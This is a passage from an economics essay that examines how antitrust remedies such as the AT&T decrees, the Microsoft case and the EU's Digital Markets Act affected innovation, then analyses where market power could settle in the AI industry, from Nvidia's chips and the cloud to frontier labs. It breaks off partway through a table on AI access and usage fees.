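Citations to the two groups moved together from 1949 to 1954. They diverged in 1955, when companies could already expect a settlement, and converged again in 1960, by which time the average Bell patent had expired. In between, other companies cited the average Bell patent about 0.135 times a year instead of the expected 0.115, an increase of 17 per cent. That amounts to one more citation a year for every 50 patents, or about 940 more in total if the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents.

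Young and small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent of sales, with lower rates for companies that licensed their own patents in return, but start-ups had few patents to offer.

To check whether a general boom in electronics had produced the pattern, the economists looked at General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT. These companies already had agreements that let them use Bell's patents, so the decree gave them nothing new. Their citations to Bell's patents did not rise.

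### Why the decree failed in telecommunications

Almost none of the additional citations came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. A manufacturer could now use Bell's technology to make a better telephone, but the Bell operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones to the network. In other industries, Bell owned useful patents but did not control the customers.

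This contrast shows that a remedy giving rivals access to a monopolist's technology helps them only if they can also reach buyers. Sharing Google's search data could fail for the same reason if Google keeps outbidding rivals to be the default search engine.

The decree also required Bell to stay out of other industries, so a start-up making hearing aids or measuring instruments could build on Bell's patents without fear that Bell would become a competitor. This makes the gains in those industries harder to interpret, because free licences alone might have achieved less.

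The effect on Bell's own research was small. Bell built on its own patents slightly less often, but the staff of Bell Labs grew from 6,000 to 12,000 between 1950 and 1960. However, AT&T had little reason to cut research, because regulators let it earn a set return on what it invested and it could still charge royalties on new patents. An unregulated company might react more strongly to losing its patents. Other companies that feared the same treatment might too, but comparing Bell's patents with similar ones cannot detect that.

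Besides citations, Watzinger and colleagues counted all new patents. In the first five years, companies other than Bell filed about 25 per cent more patents in fields where the decree had freed a Bell patent than in similar fields where it had not. The increase continued after the freed patents had expired. By this count, patenting also grew somewhat in telecommunications, but less than elsewhere. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said that the lawsuit had allowed the commercial semiconductor industry "to really get started", because Bell's liberal licensing helped people leave Bell Labs and found their own companies.

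### The break-up of AT&T in 1984

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, with much the same complaint. AT&T agreed to a break-up in January 1982 and completed it two years later. It kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and the long-distance business, while its local operations became seven independent companies. The new companies had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms and could not manufacture equipment, so they no longer had a reason to favour AT&T's equipment. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. Over roughly the same period, the number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403.

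*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares 232 narrow technology fields in which Bell had been active with neighbouring fields in which it had not. The number of patents by American inventors followed a similar path in both until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors' patents in Bell's fields were 19 per cent higher than the comparison would predict (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 31 per cent), or about 1,065 more patents a year. Inventors also worked on a wider range of problems, with 7 per cent more sub-fields receiving at least one new patent.

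At the time, many people worried that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, Watzinger and Schnitzer built an imaginary Bell from the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's record before 1982. The real Bell companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the imaginary one, a shortfall equal to 24 per cent of Bell's yearly average from 1970 to 1981. But they filed more patents that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations. Some of the shortfall may have nothing to do with the break-up. IBM makes up about half of the imaginary Bell, and it may have patented more because the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day AT&T settled.

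Arrow argued that a secure monopolist has less reason to innovate, and Bell Labs provides an example. An engineer there built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared people would make fewer calls if they might be recorded.

The results depend on how well the neighbouring fields show what would have happened otherwise. Two other changes could also explain the increase in patents. The American patent office began to grant software patents at about the same time, and regulators had just loosened the rules for data services. But the increase is still 16 per cent when software and data patents are left out. Engineers may also have left neighbouring fields for telecommunications once the market opened, which is harder to rule out. That would raise patenting in telecommunications and lower it in the neighbouring fields, so the estimate would exaggerate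 the gain for the country as a whole. Research spending by telecommunications companies outside the Bell group also rose, from about 4 to 6 per cent of sales, which suggests that they did more research and not just more patenting.

Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise of 15 per cent in oil-related patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Like AT&T, Standard Oil had controlled something its competitors needed, in this case oil transport.

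The two Bell remedies are useful to compare because they applied to the same company and market. Free patents and decades of regulation achieved little in telephone equipment while AT&T owned the main customers, and innovation rose after it lost them. This supports a break-up when a company controls a bottleneck that a court can separate cleanly, but it is much weaker support for splitting a company whose parts have no such boundary. Watzinger and Schnitzer themselves warn in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (ProMarket, 2023) that a break-up can have enormous costs and is worth ordering only if no cheaper remedy will work. The AT&T break-up also came 35 years after the first lawsuit.

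### The disputed lessons of the Microsoft case

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998, when nearly all personal computers ran its Windows operating system. Netscape's web browser threatened that position because software written for a browser could run on any computer. Microsoft used its contracts with computer makers and internet providers to keep Netscape off new machines. A judge ordered a break-up in 2000. The following year, an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly but overturned the break-up, and the government settled the case in return for rules on Microsoft's conduct.

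Supporters of enforcement credit the antitrust case against Microsoft with making room for Google. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998, and for years most people reached it through Microsoft's browser. Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine but may have held back because it was under court supervision. Sceptics reply that the remedy did nothing for Netscape, which had already lost the browser market, and that the internet would have weakened Windows anyway. Both accounts fit the facts, and nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done without the lawsuit.

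Share prices offer some evidence against the case. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (Zhang, 2024) cites a study by Bittlingmayer and Hazlett, which found that computer companies tended to lose value when the government acted against Microsoft between 1991 and 1997. If Microsoft had mainly been harming these companies, their shares should have risen. But many of them made products for Windows computers, so they would have suffered along with Microsoft. Share prices also leave out any gains to users and the value of companies that did not exist yet, such as Google.

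### Weaker local enforcement and start-ups' patents

Zhang used a budget cut to study many start-ups at once. In 2013 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division closed four of its seven field offices, in Atlanta, Cleveland, Dallas and Philadelphia. Some staff left rather than move, and the number of antitrust cases fell sharply in the 23 affected states and territories. Zhang followed 10,444 start-ups with venture capital from 2008 to 2017. The closures left about 28 per cent of them farther from the nearest office. He compared changes in their funding and patents after 2013 with those at the other start-ups, whose nearest office had stayed open.

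Start-ups in the affected areas received 17 per cent less venture funding and applied for fewer patents. Of five estimates, which count patents in the same year or up to four years later, four show falls of 12.5 to 17.2 per cent, though two of these are significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. The fifth, a fall of about 11 per cent, is not statistically significant. The fall in funding was concentrated in industries dominated by a few large companies, as we would expect if investors feared that incumbents would now behave worse.

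The closures may not have caused all of this. The comparison group includes start-ups near San Francisco and New York, where technology investment boomed after 2013. Zhang checked that the affected states' economies had not grown more slowly than those of other states, but venture capital alone could still have boomed in the comparison states. Also, the field offices dealt mainly with price-fixing and rigged bids, whereas a software start-up in Atlanta sells to the whole country, and its most dangerous competitor may be in California. A local price-fixing agreement might even help a start-up, which could undercut the higher price.

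Other studies of the same closures give conflicting evidence on what incumbents did. Ha and colleagues found that companies in the affected areas changed their executives' pay in ways that encouraged collusion with local rivals, but Deng found that such companies lost some market power. Zhang's results are useful mainly as evidence against the claim that investors prefer weak enforcement, since the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

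### What antitrust is for

Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, argued in 1978 that antitrust should serve only "consumer welfare" and that courts had been protecting inefficient businesses at shoppers' expense. American courts largely adopted this standard, under which a practice is illegal only if it harms buyers through higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Despite the name, Bork's own definition also counted producers' gains, so in the first section's example he would have objected to the deadweight loss of 450 but not to the 900 that moves from customers to the monopolist.

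Judge Easterbrook added an argument about mistakes. If a court wrongly tolerates a monopoly, high prices will attract competitors and correct the error. If it wrongly bans a useful practice, every company has to give the practice up, and competition cannot bring it back. TikTok's success against Meta supports the first half of this argument. Western Electric's history counts against it, because high prices do not attract competitors who have no way to reach customers. Bell was still buying 92 per cent of its equipment from Western Electric 26 years after the 1956 decree. (Regulation helped to protect that monopoly, so an unregulated one might not have lasted as long.)

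Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, became known for a 2017 article on Amazon. She argued that low prices can hide a growing monopoly, since a company with patient investors can sell at a loss for years and come to own the warehouses and websites its competitors depend on. She is one of the neo-Brandeisians, named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. They want antitrust to limit private power over workers, suppliers and politics as well as over buyers, and they prefer changing the structure of markets to supervising companies' conduct.

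The 1984 break-up supports their preference for structural remedies in at least one important case. But innovation rose because AT&T could no longer shut out competitors, so the case provides little evidence on whether size alone does harm. Companies that already held patents, some of them large, produced 63 per cent of the increase. Khan's claims about political power may well be right, but patent data cannot test them. Enforcers have not always needed new aims to bring cases against technology companies. *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024) describes how Scott Morton and Dinielli based their 2020 plan for an advertising case against Google on the traditional concern with prices.

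Nicolas Petit and David Teece criticize both sides for focusing on existing markets. They think competition to create new products matters far more than price competition among existing ones, and that large technology companies spend so much on research because a threat could come from anywhere. They want courts to consider those threats and what each company is capable of developing, and to give less weight to market shares.

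This describes Meta's position well. But a company that fears an unpredictable rival has reason to exclude it as well as to out-invent it, and Microsoft did both to Netscape. Teece has also praised AT&T's licensing policy, which antitrust enforcement had shaped. Watzinger and colleagues quote him and Peter Grindley calling it "one of the most unheralded contributions to economic development".

### Does enforcement tax the next founder?

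Many investors worry that punishing successful companies will discourage future founders. How much enforcement reduces a founder's expected reward depends on what courts take away and when. A founder might expect to dominate a market in ten years and then earn 675 a year from a better product and 225 a year from exclusive contracts. If a court were certain to ban the contracts eight years after the founder became dominant, the present value of the founder's expected profits would fall by 12 per cent. With a one-in-three chance of a ban, it would fall by 4 per cent.

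The same founder must first beat the current incumbent. If the incumbent's exclusive contracts reduce the start-up's chance of success from 10 to 8 per cent, the founder's expected prize falls by 20 per cent. A founder in this position would want strict enforcement, even knowing that it might one day apply to their own company.

If the court instead mistakenly made the company share its better method with competitors, ending the 675, the prize would shrink by 35 per cent. The objection is therefore strong against enforcement that punishes superior products but weak against enforcement that ends exclusion. It also has some force against strict merger control, because many founders hope to sell their companies. In Zhang's data, weaker enforcement did not make start-ups more likely to find a buyer, but the field offices handled few mergers.

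### Rules in advance: the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) bans certain practices by the largest platforms in advance, whereas a lawsuit can stop a practice only after years of argument about its effects. The Act applies to 23 services run by seven "gatekeepers": Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. For example, they may not rank their own products above similar ones from other companies, or stop app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Howell (2026), in *The EU's Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*, points out that these bans apply even where a practice does no harm. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide sales, or 20 per cent for repeated offences.

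In the deterrence formula, the DMA should shorten the delay and raise the chance of a penalty. Gatekeepers had six months to comply after the European Commission named them, and the rules took effect for the first group in March 2024. The Commission argues in its first assessment of the law, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), that ordinary competition cases would have cost more and taken much longer to achieve the same changes, if they could have achieved them at all.

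Compliance has been slower than the timetable suggests. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven investigations into possible breaches. Two had ended with fines, for Apple and Meta, and four were still open. Apple's fine of €500 million was well under 1 per cent of its yearly sales. Its dispute with the Commission over how developers sell iPhone apps appeared to be over only in August 2026 (Lovejoy, 2026, *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU*). That was almost two and a half years after the rules took effect, though still much faster than the American cases.

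A gatekeeper can formally comply with the DMA while little changes, as iPhone browsers show. Apple long required every browser on the iPhone to use Apple's engine, the software that turns a web page's code into what the user sees. The DMA obliges Apple to allow other engines. According to the campaign group Open Web Advocacy's *1,000 Days Past the DMA Deadline* (2026), no browser company has yet been able to move its existing European iPhone users to its own engine.

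### Has the DMA brought new companies into the market?

The European Commission reports that smaller browsers gained users after phones began to show a browser choice screen. New app stores have opened, and other messaging services can now exchange messages with WhatsApp. More than 40 companies, most of them small, use the new rights to transfer data. According to the Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), more than 45 per cent of users at some gatekeepers use their right to stop the company from combining their personal data across services.

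These examples show that entry has become possible where it had been difficult, but because the Commission offers no comparison group, they do not show that Europe has more innovation than it would have had without the law.

Yang makes a comparison in *Unintended effects of Digital Market Act on new entry and investment* and finds that the DMA reduced entry and investment in the industries it affects. Her data cover 1,034 records on start-ups and investments from the 27 EU member states between 2020 and 2024, but the DMA's obligations applied for only the last ten months of that period. Technology investment also fell sharply after 2021 as interest rates rose, which may have hurt digital start-ups more than others.

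CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, also argues that the DMA failed to help start-ups. *Study Finds Europe's Digital Regulation Targeting the U.S. Didn't Help Europe* (2026) examined what became of 2,276 European companies with venture capital between 2015 and 2024. Seventy per cent were sold, 6 per cent listed their shares and 24 per cent closed. The figures show how much European founders depend on acquirers, but they are a poor test of the DMA because most of the period came before its rules.

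### Prices, delayed products and the cost of compliance

Apple commissioned a study of more than 41 million App Store transactions. It found that developers who accepted Apple's new European terms paid about 10 percentage points less in commission, yet more than 90 per cent of app prices stayed the same or rose (Mobile Marketing Reads, *Apple-backed report finds EU's DMA hasn't lowered app prices*).

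Basic economics predicts this result. An extra copy of an app costs almost nothing to supply, so the developer's most profitable price is the one that brings in the most revenue. A commission takes the same percentage of revenue at any price, so cutting it lets the developer keep more without changing which price is best. If the commission on a $10 app falls from 30 to 20 per cent, the developer receives $8 instead of $7, or 14 per cent more. Buyers benefit only if the higher earnings lead to better apps or more of them, which will take longer to show.

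The clearest harm to users so far is the wait for new products. In June 2026 Apple said it would not bring its new Siri AI assistant to European iPhones and iPads for now, and gave no release date, because regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying with the DMA (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). But Apple has an interest in making the law look harmful, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the delay comes from technical difficulty and how much from bargaining.

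Nobody has a good estimate of the cost of complying with the Digital Markets Act. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that gatekeepers told the Commission that making their systems work with other companies' products is expensive and can weaken security and privacy. The Commission accepts that there are costs but does not estimate them. Howell is right that a law this important needs a full comparison of costs and benefits, though she is wrong that the evidence includes no responses from gatekeepers, because the Commission cites their submissions. The think tank CERRE's *Assessing and Improving DMA Impact* (2026) had already warned that a proper evaluation was unrealistic this year and should be ready for the next review, in 2029. Meanwhile, the European Parliament wants faster and stronger enforcement, according to Heinz and Batista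 Cabanas (2026).

### When a rule is better than a lawsuit

A rule set in advance stops harmful conduct years earlier than a lawsuit would, but it also stops harmless conduct. The exclusive contracts in the first section cost buyers 562.50 a year. If a lawsuit takes eight years to end them, the harm in the meantime has a present value of about 3,000 at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Suppose 60 per cent of such contracts harm buyers and the other 40 per cent help them, for example by encouraging distributors to invest. A general ban would also end the helpful contracts, which a court could distinguish from the harmful ones.

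The ban saves buyers 60 per cent of 3,000, or 1,800 on average. It also permanently ends the helpful contracts. If these are worth B a year to buyers, the average loss is 40 per cent of B/0.10, or 4B. The ban is therefore better if B is below 450. If only 30 per cent of the contracts are harmful, this limit falls to about 130.

Rules set in advance make most sense for practices that are usually harmful and easy to recognise, such as a platform forbidding developers to mention lower prices elsewhere. They make less sense for decisions about how a new product should work. Requiring Apple to open Siri AI to competitors from the first day could bring those competitors in sooner or delay the product for everyone, and regulators can learn little from past cases about which is more likely.

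## Where market power could settle in the AI industry

AI reaches its users through a chain of separate markets. Companies such as Nvidia design chips, and specialised factories make them. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent them out. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic use the chips to train and run models, which people use through websites, phones and office software. Early in the AI boom, the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked economists whether a handful of companies would dominate the industry. Richard Schmalensee objected that there would "ultimately be multiple markets". Profits now differ widely between those markets. Nvidia keeps two thirds of its revenue as operating profit, while OpenAI spends about twice its revenue.

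### How one layer can take the profit of the whole chain

In the first section's example, a service costs 40 to supply and demand is P = 100 − Q. Suppose the 40 covers the chips, the data centre, the model and the app together. If one company controls the supply of chips and the other layers stay competitive, it can add 30 to the price of its chips and collect the whole monopoly profit of 900 without owning the other layers.

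Buyers do worse if a second company controls another layer, for example if one lab controls models. The chip company still adds 30, so the lab's costs come to 70. The lab then adds its own margin, which raises the price to 85, and only 15 customers buy.

| Layers with a monopoly | Price | Customers | Monopoly profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Chips | 70 | 30 | 900 | 450 |
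| Chips and models, separate owners | 85 | 15 | 450 + 225 | 112.50 |
| Chips and models, one owner | 70 | 30 | 900 | 450 |

The two separate monopolists earn 675 between them, so they would gain 225 by merging. Buyers would gain too, because the price would fall back to 70. Cloud companies and labs that design their own chips have a similar motive, since they avoid paying Nvidia's margin.

But a company that owns several layers can also shut out rivals. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* distinguishes two ways of doing this. In input foreclosure, a company limits competing labs' access to computing power. In customer foreclosure, it uses its control of devices and operating systems to keep those labs from reaching users.

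### Nvidia's share and margin

Nvidia mainly sells graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI well because they do many calculations at once. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on Nvidia's competitors, puts Nvidia's share of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, at about 90 per cent. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of this revenue. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, was 74.8 per cent.

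According to Huxiu, this margin is about 20 percentage points above that of Nvidia's nearest competitor, which gives a rough idea of what Nvidia's position is worth. A chip that sells for $30,000 at a 75 per cent margin costs $7,500 to make. At a 55 per cent margin, it would sell for about $16,700. If Nvidia had sold everything at that margin, its revenue for the quarter would have been about $51 billion lower.

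The $51 billion includes innovation profit, since customers also pay more because Nvidia's chips are better or arrive sooner. It is therefore not an estimate of monopoly rent, but it does show how much money is at stake in separating the two.

Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive before the third-quarter results came out. One quarter is too short to judge whether the company's profits will last without him.

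### CUDA and the supply of advanced chips

Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia owns and that works only with its hardware. Anyone who moves to another company's chips must adapt and retest that software. CUDA also has a network effect. Programmers learn it because many employers use Nvidia chips, and employers buy Nvidia chips partly because they can find programmers and ready-made software for them.

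Suppose a rival's chips would cut a customer's spending on chips by 30 per cent, but adapting the customer's software would cost $100 million. A company that spends $50 million a year on chips would need almost seven years to recover that cost, while one that spends $10 billion a year would need less than two weeks. This helps explain why the biggest buyers have gone furthest in developing alternatives, and why CUDA may protect Nvidia's sales to smaller customers for longer. AI that writes software could make switching cheaper for everyone.

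A rival also needs access to manufacturing capacity. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes chips for Nvidia and many of its competitors, and Nvidia has secured much of TSMC's most advanced capacity through a long partnership. Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The increase may only reflect expected demand, but a company with an equally good design can't use capacity that Nvidia has reserved.

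Suppliers could also take more of the profit. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent in the next quarter, which more expensive components could explain as easily as stronger competition. Other bottlenecks may lie further up the supply chain. The Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses basic processor designs to other companies while competing with them in data-centre chips (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*).

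### Who is challenging Nvidia

Several of Nvidia's biggest customers are also trying to replace its chips. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and have begun selling them to others. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for chips from other suppliers. About 150 start-ups are working on more than 200 designs, many of them for inference, which means running a trained model.

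So far, these companies have taken little of the market. AMD, the second-largest GPU maker, more than doubled its data-centre revenue to $6.7 billion in a quarter when Nvidia's total revenue was about $96 billion. Huxiu reports that even Google and Amazon still spend most of their investment budgets on Nvidia products. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's lead as growing even in inference, which looked like the easiest part of the market to enter because different kinds of chip can do it well.

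Nvidia has lost far more ground in China, where American export controls keep out its most advanced chips. Its share of China's data-centre AI chips fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose to 28 per cent, according to the research firm IDC's figures in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Chinese suppliers together now have more than half of their home market, though Nvidia still leads in chips for training the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

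The Chinese case shows only that customers can manage without Nvidia's best chips when they have to. A buyer in Texas can still get the chips that Huawei's customers cannot, and so has much less reason to pay to rewrite its software.

### Cloud computing

Google, Amazon and Microsoft held two thirds of the world's cloud computing market in 2025, according to the campaign group OMI. A new competitor must raise enormous sums to build data centres, and customers find it costly to move their data and software. All three companies also develop AI models, so they compete with some of the labs that rent their computers. Bologa quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI with lower prices or better access to chips.

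Nvidia's sales suggest that the biggest cloud companies have a weaker hold on AI computing than on the cloud as a whole. These companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and their share of these sales rose from about 31 to 44 per cent.

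Newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius are among the first to receive Nvidia's latest system. Nvidia has good reason to supply them, because they have less bargaining power without chips of their own, and selling to them makes Nvidia less dependent on Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Customers may therefore have more cloud companies to choose from without any wider choice of chips.

### The cost of a frontier model

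*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) analyses the cost of frontier models, the most capable models available, and whether competition between the labs that make them will last. Training a model requires a large upfront investment in computing power, data and skilled staff, while each later use costs comparatively little. A lab with more customers can therefore spread the same training cost over more sales.

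Suppose two labs each spend $6 billion a year on training, plus $40 a year to serve each subscriber. The smaller lab has 50 million subscribers, so its average cost per subscriber is $160 a year, of which $120 is for training. The larger lab has 200 million, so its average cost is $70, of which $30 is for training. If both charge $100 a year, the smaller lab loses $3 billion a year and the larger one makes $6 billion.

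Economists call this advantage economies of scale. Economies of scope add to it, because the same model can write software, translate documents and answer medical questions. A lab that already sells a coding assistant can offer a translator for much less than a company that has to train a model from scratch.

Labs that compete fiercely still have to cover the cost of training. If two labs have interchangeable models, each gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above $40 per subscriber. At $40, both lose the whole $6 billion spent on training. Both can survive only if their models differ enough for customers to pay more, or if investors keep covering the losses.

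### When a market tips to one firm

Korinek and Vipra raise two concerns about competition: vertical integration, in which one company owns several layers of the chain, and market tipping, in which one company ends up with nearly all the customers. Economies of scale make tipping possible but do not guarantee it. Tipping depends on whether a lead grows faster than rivals can copy it.

For example, suppose one lab's model is 10 points better than its rival's on some measure of quality, and the extra revenue and data from this lead widen it by 30 per cent with each new generation of models. If the rival closes half of the gap each generation by copying, the lead shrinks from 10 to 8 and then to 6.4. If the rival closes only a fifth of the gap, the lead grows to 11 and then to 12.1, and the market heads towards a single firm.

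Users' data, exclusive access to computing power and high switching costs make the market more likely to tip toward one firm. This is less likely when staff change jobs, labs publish their methods or customers use several models at once. Customers who want different things can also keep several firms in business. For example, a hospital may pay for reliability while a games company wants the cheapest model.

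The market has not tipped towards a single company so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* contrasts fears of monopoly with the present market, in which switching costs are low and models are fairly interchangeable.

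Revenue is more concentrated than these comparisons suggest. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* cites research finding that closed models, which customers can use only through their owners' services, had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. Closed models therefore earned about six times as much per unit of use as open ones. Brookings attributes the difference to lock-in. But a company may also pay six times as much for a model that finishes a task on which a cheaper one fails, in which case the difference is mostly innovation profit.

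### Falling prices and heavy losses

The cost of using AI has fallen quickly. The investment firm BOND concluded in 2025 that models were expensive to train but becoming cheap to run, and that their makers were losing the power to set prices. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) gives figures showing that the price of GPUs relative to other goods fell by a factor of about 43 between 2010 and 2024.

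Falling prices alone are weak evidence of competition, because a monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall. Arrow's secure monopolist passed on half of its saving, while a competitive industry would have passed on all of it. Profits are better evidence. Nvidia, for example, has kept a gross margin of about 75 per cent while computing has become much cheaper.

| Latest quarter | Revenue | Compared with a year earlier | Operating profit | Share of revenue |
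|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8bn | 2 times | $77.5bn | 67% |
| Anthropic | $17bn | 12 times | −$0.6bn | −3% |
| OpenAI | $10bn | Almost 3 times | −$10.9bn (adjusted) | −109% |

Anthropic's figures come from a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026), and OpenAI's come from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Anthropic's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, so the net loss is a poor measure of whether the business makes money.

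Nvidia's operating profit was almost three times the two labs' combined revenue. Anthropic had made an operating profit in the previous quarter but returned to a loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. We would expect this if computing power is scarce and models have close substitutes, because customers' spending on AI then passes through the labs to the companies that supply chips and data centres.

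### Why losses do not rule out future rents

Investors may accept years of losses to win a position that later pays well. A lab might expect to lose $10 billion a year for four years, then have a one-in-three chance of earning $20 billion a year for ever. At a 10 per cent discount rate, the losses have a present value of about $32 billion. The possible profits have a present value of about $46 billion after allowing for the two-in-three chance of failure, so the investment makes sense.

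If imitators erode those profits by 20 per cent a year, as Nordhaus assumed for innovations in general, the profits are worth only $15 billion and investors should refuse. People who fund heavy losses therefore need to expect very large profits, good odds of earning them or profits that last, and those expectations may be wrong.

AI as Normal Technology finds that the companies that provided infrastructure for earlier technologies overwhelmingly failed to capture the value they created. AI labs could fail in the same way if they keep selling access to interchangeable models. But the essay predicts that they will move "up the stack" into products for particular kinds of work, which would be harder to replace.

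A company that pays an AI lab only to answer separate questions can change suppliers in an afternoon. If the lab's software also keeps the company's records, follows its procedures and carries out tasks in its other systems, changing could take a year. The lab could then raise its price by almost as much as the move would cost. AI labs' current losses are compatible with that outcome, but also with an industry that never earns much. A clearer sign of market power would be a lab that raises its prices and keeps its customers even though a rival has an equally good model.

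### Distribution to users

OpenAI has shown that a company can reach a huge audience without owning a phone or an operating system. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). The weekly and monthly figures are not comparable, and neither is a market share, since many people use both products.

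Google can promote Gemini to people who already use its search engine, Chrome and Android, and Microsoft can promote its own AI to people who use its office software. Google's existing reach may explain part of Gemini's growth, though its models also improved. The order in the search case prevents Google from making exclusive contracts for Gemini, but not from promoting it in products Google owns.

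Close competition between labs could make the owner of a popular device richer. Suppose a phone maker sells the position of default AI assistant, which would earn the best lab $5 billion a year and the second best $4 billion. The best lab wins by paying just over $4 billion and keeps less than $1 billion. If the two labs were equally good, the phone maker would get nearly all the profit. Apple sold the default position in search in a similar way, but Google faced no close rival and so could keep more of the profit.

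### Athey and Scott Morton's model of an AI monopoly

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines what happens to a country whose businesses buy AI from a single foreign supplier. The supplier can charge a usage fee that rises with a firm's output, similar to a price per query. It can also charge each firm a one-time fee for access to the technology, similar to an annual licence.

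The main model has two sectors. Firms in the first sell slightly different products and can replace all their unskilled workers with AI, though they still need skilled ones. The displaced workers move to the second sector, which does not use AI, and their wages fall because each additional worker there adds less to output.

Standard theory suggests that a monopolist should keep its usage fee low and make its money from the access fee, as a fairground might charge for admission and let visitors ride for free. A high usage fee discourages use, while an access fee only transfers money. Athey and Scott Morton's result differs because the number of firms can change. An access fee makes some firms unprofitable, which leaves customers with fewer products, and a usage fee raises the price of each product. The money from both fees leaves the country, which reduces national income.

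The model can produce a "double harm" to displaced workers: their wages fall when firms adopt AI, and they are harmed again when the supplier raises its fees. Each firm in the model either uses AI or does not, so a slightly higher fee raises prices without bringing back any jobs, as long as AI remains the cheaper method. In many other models, more expensive AI helps displaced workers because firms hire some of them back.

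Suppose AI reduces a worker's wage from 100 to 90. If competition between AI suppliers lowers the cost of living by 6 per cent, the worker can buy about 4 per cent less than before. If a monopolist charges enough to stop prices from falling, the worker can buy 10 per cent less.

The second harm is most likely when skilled and unskilled workers can easily do each other's jobs in the second sector. If that sector needs both kinds of worker in nearly fixed proportions, skilled workers who move there from the first sector make unskilled workers more useful, and unskilled workers may even gain from higher AI fees.

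### Why capping one fee raises the other

The supplier cannot charge without limit, because a firm can always go back to the old method. Athey and Scott Morton derive the highest usage fee that firms will accept:

highest usage fee = old cost × (F/(F + A))^(1/(σ − 1)) − cost of skilled labour.

The old cost is what one unit costs to produce without AI, F is the fixed cost every firm must pay whether or not it uses AI, A is the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between the firms' products. The higher the supplier sets the access fee, the lower the usage fee that firms will accept.

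Let the old cost be 100, skilled labour cost 40 per unit, F be $64,000 and σ be 3, which makes the exponent one half. If wages and national income stay the same, the supplier could choose any of these combinations:

| Access fee | Highest usage fee | Firm's cost per unit | Number of firms | Cost adjusted for variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $36,000 | 40 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
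| $114,000 | 20 | 60 | 36 | 100 |

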